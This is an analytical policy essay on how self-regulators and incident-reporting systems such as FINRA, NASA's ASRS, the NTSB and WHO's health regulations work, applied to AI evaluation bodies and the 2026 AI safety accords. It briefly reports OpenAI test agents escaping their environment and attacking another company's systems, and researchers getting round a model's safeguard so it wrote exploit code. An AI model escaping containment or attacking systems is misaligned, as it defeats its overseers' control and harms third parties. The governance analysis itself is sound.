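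On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or the time for seeking review had passed. According to WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority*, the court thought that expulsion without this review probably broke the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far the government can hand its powers to private organisations. The court did not stop FINRA's fast-track case against Alpine. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) explains that expulsion would have caused Alpine irreparable harm because a firm that FINRA expels must leave the entire securities industry. The three judges agreed about expulsion but split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024).

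The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. FINRA changed its rules so that a fast-track expulsion takes effect only after SEC review. The remaining constitutional questions went back to the district court, which dismissed Alpine's challenge. Alpine had not filed an appeal when AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reported the ruling.

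FINRA therefore kept nearly all its powers, but its most severe penalty no longer takes effect by default in these cases. If the SEC is slow, an offending firm stays in business longer. The limit exists because expulsion from FINRA has much the same effect as losing a government licence, whereas a chemical company that lost its place in Responsible Care could go on making chemicals.

Even with these powers, plenty of misconduct remains. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member until his enormous fraud collapsed in 2008. Nobody knows how much more misconduct there would be without FINRA, because there is no comparable group of non-members.

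### When punishing a rival is illegal

A trade association without FINRA's legal backing cannot simply copy FINRA's penalties. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to punish a rival can be such an agreement. King and Lenox give this as one reason Responsible Care's penalties were weak.

The Supreme Court ruled against such a scheme in 1941. Dress designers in the Fashion Originators' Guild had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild sent out investigators, held hearings and fined members who supplied blacklisted shops. The Court held that the boycott would not have been justified even if copying had been unlawful. The members had set up a private system of justice for a whole trade without authority from the legislature.

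Government supervision can protect an industry's self-policing from antitrust law. In the 1950s the New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas dealer, and refused to tell him why. In 1963 the Supreme Court let him sue under antitrust law, noting that the SEC had no power to review what the exchange had done to him. In 1975 the Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had authority over them and had actively used it. NERC's fines for breaking electricity reliability rules likewise rest on a statute and a supervising regulator.

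In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative for stationery shops did not automatically break antitrust law by expelling a member, provided that it lacked market power and did not control something competitors needed. Expulsion deters members only if it hurts them, but the more it damages their ability to compete, the greater the association's legal risk.

INPO avoids most of this problem because it relies on embarrassment, an insurer's judgement and the NRC. American law generally protects a company or association that takes its concerns to the government.

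### The AI companies' request

The same question arose in the AI industry in September 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another company's systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes worries inside the companies about antitrust and reports that Anthropic had earlier asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination were allowed.

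Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded within days. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. According to Bloomberg, which the same report cites, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver, as they had been doing for several weeks.

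Lehane and Amodei may have meant different things. Discussing safety can be as harmless as warning a rival about a security flaw. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this doesn't settle whether companies can coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. It adds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which eases the antitrust risks of joint research, would only partly protect such an agreement.

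Current and former officials mostly doubted that an exemption was necessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until 2024, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any AI company with a specific concern. These answers are reasonable for a company that wants to share test results, but less reassuring for one that wants its rivals to accept a binding limit, because an official's assurance does not stop a private company from suing.

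Clearer guidance might help with the easier cases. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and are preparing new ones. Ferguson opposed the withdrawal, which he said had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). His suspicion of an exemption is therefore consistent with telling companies more precisely what they may do. An article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies could promise in new guidance to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against its harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

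Neither guidance nor a waiver for conversations would clearly let AI companies punish one another. If several of them agreed to cut off a rival that broke a safety commitment, the case would resemble the dress designers' boycott. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a body on FINRA's model. Such a body would probably need a statute and a supervising agency before it could safely expel or fine anyone.

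*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In November, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reported a new lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, so a judge may have to consider whether such coordination is legal before Congress does.

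## What makes organisations report their own failures?

FINRA can examine its members' records, but most coordinating bodies learn of a failure only if someone inside the member organisation tells them. Members tend to hide failures from a body that punishes them for failing, but they may ignore a body that has no power to punish. Any scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents will face the same conflict.

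The repeated game described earlier treated *q*, the chance that others detect a breach, as fixed. When a body relies on its members' own reports, heavier penalties can reduce that chance. Suppose a member has had a failure that nobody else knows about, and the normal penalty is *F*. If the member hides it, the body still finds out with probability *q*, and then adds a further penalty, *H*, for the concealment. If the member reports it, the penalty is *G*. A member that cares only about penalties will report if:

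***G* ≤ *q*(*F* + *H*)**

Suppose the penalty for a failure, *F*, is 10, and the chance that a hidden failure is discovered, *q*, is 0.1. If the body treats reported and hidden failures alike, the penalty for a reported failure, *G*, is 10 and the extra penalty for a hidden one, *H*, is 0. The member then expects a penalty of 1 if it hides the failure and 10 if it reports it, so it keeps quiet. The body can remove this incentive to hide by cutting *G* to 1 or raising *H* to 90. Few bodies could collect a penalty of 100 from a member that is free to leave, so leniency is usually more practical.

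If *q* is 0.9, a penalty of 9 for a reported failure is already low enough. Leniency therefore matters most for failures that outsiders would seldom notice, such as near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and much less for plane crashes. American pilots have had a safe harbour for about 50 years, which is a legal promise, within stated limits, not to use a report to punish the reporter.

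### Why pilots write to NASA

On 1 December 1974, while approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this crash.

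The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but it also fines pilots and suspends their licences. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the FAA quickly recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the programme. It asked NASA, which does aviation research but does not regulate airlines, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. Anyone can report to it, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

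NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
2. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail.
3. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, with a date stamp as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
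4. Analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

The FAA gives reporters two kinds of protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. It doesn't ask NASA for the reports, and a federal regulation forbids it to use them in enforcement. It also recognises that it may learn of a mistake in some other way, perhaps from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong height. In that case the pilot can produce the stamped strip, and the FAA will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if four conditions hold:

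- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still make a formal finding of violation, which makes the pilot ineligible for the waiver for five years. The ten-day limit also means that pilots often have to report before they know whether the FAA has noticed anything.

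NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporters' names attached. The waiver also has a weaker legal basis than the rule against using the reports, because it appears in an advisory circular, which does not have the force of law.

These protections are for people, and companies have other reasons to keep quiet. Many airlines run their own reporting programmes under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' union. NASA warns that a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps its competitors, and that the rest of the industry learns nothing from reports a company keeps to itself. NLR's *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information* describes a separate FAA programme that gives airlines an incentive to disclose incidents. Pilots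 can also report to NASA's ASRS without their employer's permission, so it can receive reports of problems that an airline would have preferred to keep private.

### More reports, fewer accidents?

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has collected over 2.3 million. These numbers are good evidence that people trust the system, but they cannot measure how safe flying is.

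Suppose that airlines fly a million flights a year, that 2 in every 1,000 involve a serious mistake, and that crews report a tenth of these mistakes to NASA. NASA receives 200 reports. If mistakes then become half as common and crews report 30% of them, NASA receives 300 reports, even though flying has become safer.

Actual report counts also change for reasons that make them hard to interpret. According to NASA (2021), the number of reports it received fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation says air traffic controllers' share of reports rose from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent in 2010 and 2011. Controllers then sent far fewer reports directly to NASA once they had their own programme.

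People also tend to interpret both rises and falls in reporting as good news. When the number of reports to ASRS in a year passed 100,000 again in 2023, NASA called this a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports from charter airlines fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) listed better safety as a possible cause, but added that members might simply be reporting less.

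The reports are also not a representative sample. The waiver is most valuable to a pilot who suspects that the FAA has noticed something, so ASRS probably receives more reports of visible mistakes than invisible ones. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA doesn't verify the reports. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, under 20 per cent of reports enter the database. The database is most useful for finding out what can go wrong and why.

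ASRS also has no direct authority to fix anything. It had sent more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, and the recipients decide what to do about them. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that could confuse pilots, although the marking already met the official standard. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical stages of flight. NASA also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

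### Investigators who cannot give orders

Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of certain serious incidents. Its investigators can demand documents, summon witnesses and take wreckage for testing. The Board then publishes what it thinks was the probable cause. The law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies a little less reason to fight its conclusions.

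Congress separated the Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974. The department's agencies regulate transport, and the FAA also runs air traffic control, so an investigation may reveal the government's own mistakes. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the Board blamed Boeing, which had delivered the plane without four bolts, but it also found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing had been ineffective. The Board can demand evidence, but in this case it could not obtain the required record of the panel's opening because Boeing's workers had never made one.

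The NTSB cannot order Boeing, the FAA or anybody else to change. It tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* that it "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment". Congress gave it one means of putting pressure on the Secretary of Transportation. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the Secretary must reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days, state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give reasons for any refusal. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. This law does not bind manufacturers, railways or airlines, although the Board asks them to reply within the same periods.

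According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations the Board has closed since 1967. That is a high rate for a body with no power to insist, but it leaves out recommendations that are still open. An agency that neither adopts a recommendation nor formally refuses it can keep it out of the calculation for years. At the end of 2025 the Board had 197 open recommendations to the transport agencies and the Coast Guard for which it considered the response unacceptable:

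| Agency | Open recommendations with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|
| Road vehicle safety regulator | 62 |
| FAA | 60 |
| Railway safety regulator | 38 |
| Truck and bus safety regulator | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 11 |
| Other transport offices | 14 |

InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found a worse record than the overall rate suggests. The Board had closed nearly a quarter of the recommendations as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after another crash.

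Compliance with recommendations, as with treaties, also depends on how much they require. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington State in 2022, the Canadian manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual as the Board had asked, although no American law required it to reply. Rewriting a manual costs much less than fitting a new device to thousands of aircraft.

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, DC, killing all 67 people on board. In March the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made urgent recommendations about a helicopter route that passed too close to the airport's runways, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once. The Board made 50 recommendations in its final report in January 2026, but according to NTSB (2026), many of the serious safety gaps remained in late July. The Board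 wants aircraft to carry equipment that, in its simulations, could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the collision. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that the Senate and the House had each produced a bill but had not agreed on a common text.

Data on close encounters were available before this collision, but the FAA had not used them to move the helicopter route, so a lack of information wasn't the main problem. The Board found that between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically more than 15,000 times.

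### Protection without a reason to share

The US government has tried to get companies to share warnings of cyber attacks by protecting them from the legal consequences of sharing. Automated Indicator Sharing, which the government's cybersecurity agency has run since 2016, passes technical signs of an attack between computers, such as the internet address of a server that sends out malicious software. If a bank spots such an address, the system can warn a hospital within minutes.

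Companies share information about cyber threats voluntarily under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects them from lawsuits over what they share if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and public-records requests, and restricts regulators' use of the information against the companies that supplied it. These protections are broader than those the FAA gives pilots.

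It has not been enough. In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent department, reported that participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that shared indicators had dropped by 93 per cent. One large federal contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns, and the agency had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors. An earlier report had found that very few participants outside government were contributing anything. A follow-up in 2025 found that the volume of sharing had risen again but depended on a few partners.

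Companies can also warn one another through industry groups and commercial services, so the figures don't prove that they stopped. But the figures do show that legal protection achieves little by itself. Participants could receive everybody else's indicators without contributing any, a temptation problem like those described earlier. The Act reduced the legal risk of sharing but, unlike NASA's reporting system for pilots, gave participants no benefit that depended on it.

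The protection has also become unreliable. Congress let the 2015 law lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November, and in early 2026 extended it only until 30 September 2026. A company's lawyers may hesitate to approve a permanent data connection when the legal protection for it needs renewing every few months. For major cyber incidents, Congress has instead chosen compulsory reporting. A 2022 law provides for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report these incidents to the government within 72 hours.

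### The price of an honest warning

Governments have a duty to report some of their own bad news. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 members that the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, a country must assess any outbreak that might spread abroad. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that the event may be an international emergency. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always qualify. For others, officials answer four questions:

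- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify.

WHO cannot fine a country that stays silent or send in inspectors without its consent. It can use press reports and other unofficial sources, and ask a government to confirm them. It learned of Covid-19 this way on 31 December 2019, when its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked the government for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although its regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. A WHO team visited Wuhan a year later but had trouble getting raw data on early cases, and in 2025 WHO's advisers on the origin of the virus were still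 waiting for information they had requested from China.

South Africa followed the regulations when it told WHO on 24 November 2021 about a new variant of the virus, soon named Omicron, which its scientists had found unusually quickly. Within days, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry protested that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished". Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. The United States kept its ban on travellers from eight southern African countries until the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely among Americans.

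The International Health Regulations are meant to protect countries that report outbreaks. Restrictions should rest on scientific evidence and go no further than necessary, and a government that significantly disrupts travel must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO may then ask it to reconsider. Governments face no penalty for breaking these rules, so one that fears its voters more than WHO's disapproval will probably close its borders.

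In the reporting condition above, *G* was therefore large for South Africa, and *q* might have been small because other countries could have taken weeks to trace the variant to southern Africa, or might never have done so. A government that expects such treatment can run fewer laboratory tests, and so have less to report, without breaking the rules. Nobody can count the outbreaks that governments have failed to find for this reason. South Africa still chose to report, which shows that governments consider more than penalties.

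Amendments to the regulations took effect in September 2025. They create a higher alert, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee of member countries to help implement them. They also aim to improve poorer countries' access to medicines and money, which could make reporting more worthwhile. They add no penalties for hiding an outbreak or for punishing a country that reports one. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

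### Four separate powers

These reporting systems suggest that a body needs four different powers, or partners that hold them: to require reports, to protect reporters, to investigate, and to follow up.

| System | Require a report | Protect the reporter | Investigate | Follow up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | No | Yes: confidentiality, and a limited waiver by the FAA | No, apart from calls to reporters | Alerts only |
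| NTSB | Yes, for accidents | Partly: reports stay out of damages suits | Yes | Recommendations; the Secretary of Transportation must answer |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | No | Yes, while the 2015 law is in force | No | No |
| International Health Regulations | Yes, but with no penalty | Weakly: travel bans need reasons | Only with the country's consent | Advice and requests |

ASRS can't require reports, so it can't measure how often anything goes wrong. That limitation is probably acceptable, because ASRS depends on candour, which compulsion might reduce. The NTSB's inability to insist on changes has done more harm, since some of the hazards it identifies remain until another accident. Automated Indicator Sharing lost most of its volume when it could neither require contributions nor reward them. WHO lacks the power to investigate, which is part of the reason the origin of a pandemic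 remains unresolved.

There is a good reason to divide these powers among several organisations. In American aviation, NASA protects people who report failures, the NTSB investigates accidents, and the FAA can order changes. The FAA's power to punish doesn't deter people from reporting, because NASA acts as an intermediary. It even encourages them to report, since a waiver is useful only if they would otherwise face a real penalty.

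Separating reporting from punishment works only if whoever controls the punishment agrees to hold back. The FAA could waive its own fines. Congress could block lawsuits against companies that share cyber threats, but it couldn't stop customers from leaving a company that admitted a breach. WHO could only thank South Africa for reporting the Omicron variant, because other governments controlled the travel bans that followed.

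## How much authority does a shared AI evaluation body need?

In pre-deployment evaluation, researchers test an unreleased AI model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that it will act outside the limits its operators set. A company that lets outsiders do this gives them early access to its most valuable product and may get results it dislikes. In Britain and the United States, government testers see new models only because developers agree. The European Commission has had a legal right to demand access since August 2026.

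### Who tests models, and by what right

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, compare testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from 2024. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They gave the network its current name and refocused it on measurement when they met in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain is coordinating the network in 2026.

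In July 2026 the network completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), on automated evaluations. These evaluations give a model a fixed set of tasks and score each answer without direct human judgement, often by using another language model as the marker. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the guidance as help for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

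Small differences in method can produce very different results. Suppose a model can break into a test server on one attempt in ten. One institute gives it a single attempt per server and reports a success rate of 10 per cent. Another allows ten attempts per server, counts one success as enough and reports 65 per cent, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Both reports are accurate, but a minister who read both would think they described different models.

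This is a matching problem, so the network can make progress without power over its members. An institute that adopts the common method gives up little and gains results it can compare with others'. Members with very different powers can also work on the problem together. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian paper, belongs to a series that also includes papers by the EU's AI Office, which can enforce a law, and Singapore's institute. The members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems, meaning a model together with its tools and safeguards, but AISI reports that they have not yet settled how to do it.

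Shared testing methods do not give an institute access to models, and each institute has to arrange that access itself. Britain set up AISI in 2023. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, but no British law requires developers to give it access to them.

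The American centre has a similar basis. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda giving the institute access to major models before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by May 2026 it had carried out more than 40 evaluations. That number is good evidence that developers take part, but it does not measure the centre's effect, which would be how often a finding led a developer to change or delay a release.

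### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside an AI company. Chief executives of several leading developers called for such evaluators in September 2026. Soon afterwards more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

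1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and customers' privacy, and only through a process with a time limit.
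4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, the company announced its programme, with staff from four outside organisations as "embedded assessors". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics found that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee OpenAI had not pre-approved contacted its assessors, they would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

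An employee would probably hesitate to raise a worry under that rule. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says it has given assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The programme may well give outsiders more access than they had before, but it does not meet the Forum's fifth condition, and the Forum can only complain about that.

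### The EU's powers

The EU's AI Act does not depend on developers' consent. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, and must reduce the risks they find. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can:

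- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code;
- require the developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed;
- require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU;
- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

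The Commission can impose the fine on a developer that refuses access to its model, so refusing is not a cheap way to avoid evaluation. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A large company could pay that, but it is far more than an embarrassing press report would cost. The Act does not require approval before a release, and developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

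### Washington steps in

The American government has no general law of this kind, but it intervened twice in 2026 in what developers could do with their models. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. TechCentral, a South African news site, reported that Amazon researchers had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that its rivals' weaker models could do the same, but it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide overnight and restored them only after two weeks of negotiation.

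The second intervention tested voluntary access. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure, which meant that AISI could not see them early. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

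On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change in a speech the next day. The White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

The reports disagree about how firm the original instruction was. Reuters describes a request, LBC a ban, and Bloomberg a policy that required White House approval first. If it was only a request, Anthropic still complied, having seen in June what the US government could do to a company that displeased it. AISI could make no comparable threat, and no British official could fine the company or keep the model out of Britain, so Narayan had to lobby. He credited a recent summit involving King Charles with getting the right people to talk.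 When Bloomberg asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The known damage was small. British testers lost early access to at least one model for some weeks, and there is no evidence that they missed a danger as a result. But the episode shows that voluntary access depends on the consent of both the developer and its own government.

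A British law requiring access would have given Anthropic a reason to resist Washington, but it might also have left the company with conflicting orders from two governments. The EU could face the same problem, and nobody yet knows whose instructions an American developer would follow.

### Plans for a stronger body

About a month after the June shutdown, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The AI companies would pay for it and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and developers of open-source models. At first, leading developers would voluntarily submit their models for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have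 to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis thought companies would take part partly for the prestige of being important enough to test. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Tom Wheeler, a former head of America's communications regulator, was more critical. He compared the plan with FATF and the Basel committee on banking, which he argued worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. In FATF's case banks impose the penalties, and the first stage of Hassabis's plan has no equivalent.

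In a June essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a federal agency like the FAA, with statutory authority to block unsafe models. That would settle who can stop a release, but it needs an act of Congress, and a White House adviser had already ruled out "an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up their own standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026). Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body would set standards for testing models and certify outside auditors, but that nobody had defined its enforcement powers.

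The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. A draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's (2026) Chinese summary of the report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did more. The companies had not decided whether the new authority would test models itself. Some in the working group wanted it to add to CAISI's tests because they doubted CAISI had the resources to do enough.

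### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed a different arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

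1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and must see that the company fixes any problems.

Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor. The Accord does not set a single way of testing, but the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. They agreed on dates with the White House, according to a Reuters report of 3 December carried by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee "will aim"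 to have met.

These dates make it easier to see who has kept the commitment, but they set no standard for what an adequate audit would contain. A company could meet every deadline with an auditor who examines little, just as a chemical plant could earn a Responsible Care certificate without cutting its emissions.

The consequences of missing a deadline are also unclear. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, while Trump told reporters there should be "tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute piece on the same pact, suggests that the FTC could act against a company that breaks its public promise. It also points out that the pact names no sanctions and no official to decide whether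 a company's controls are "robust".

The government may fill some of these gaps. Its AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, until about mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to examine model control and accountability, among other risks.

### A danger found two days before release

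Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday, and on Wednesday a tester finds that it can break into hospital networks with very little human help. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic, much as Anthropic did in June, and wants to go ahead. Checking the result properly would take 30 days. What happens next depends on who did the testing.

Under a voluntary agreement, the tester is a government institute such as AISI or CAISI. The developer and that government learn of the finding at once, and the institute can warn hospitals and security agencies but cannot stop the release. The institute's own sanction is to stop cooperating, which would hurt it more than the developer because it would also lose access to the next model. The US government could use export controls, as it did in June, but there is no published procedure for when it would do so.

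If the tester is an industry body like the one Hassabis proposed, it should already have had the model for up to 28 days, so a finding this late would be unusual. In the voluntary stage, the developer could release the model anyway and lose some standing with its peers. In the later stage, the law would forbid it to deploy a model that had failed. The Standards Authority falls somewhere in between, since its founders had not said in September what it could do to a member. If rivals agreed on their own to punish the developer, they would face the same antitrust problem as the dress designers.

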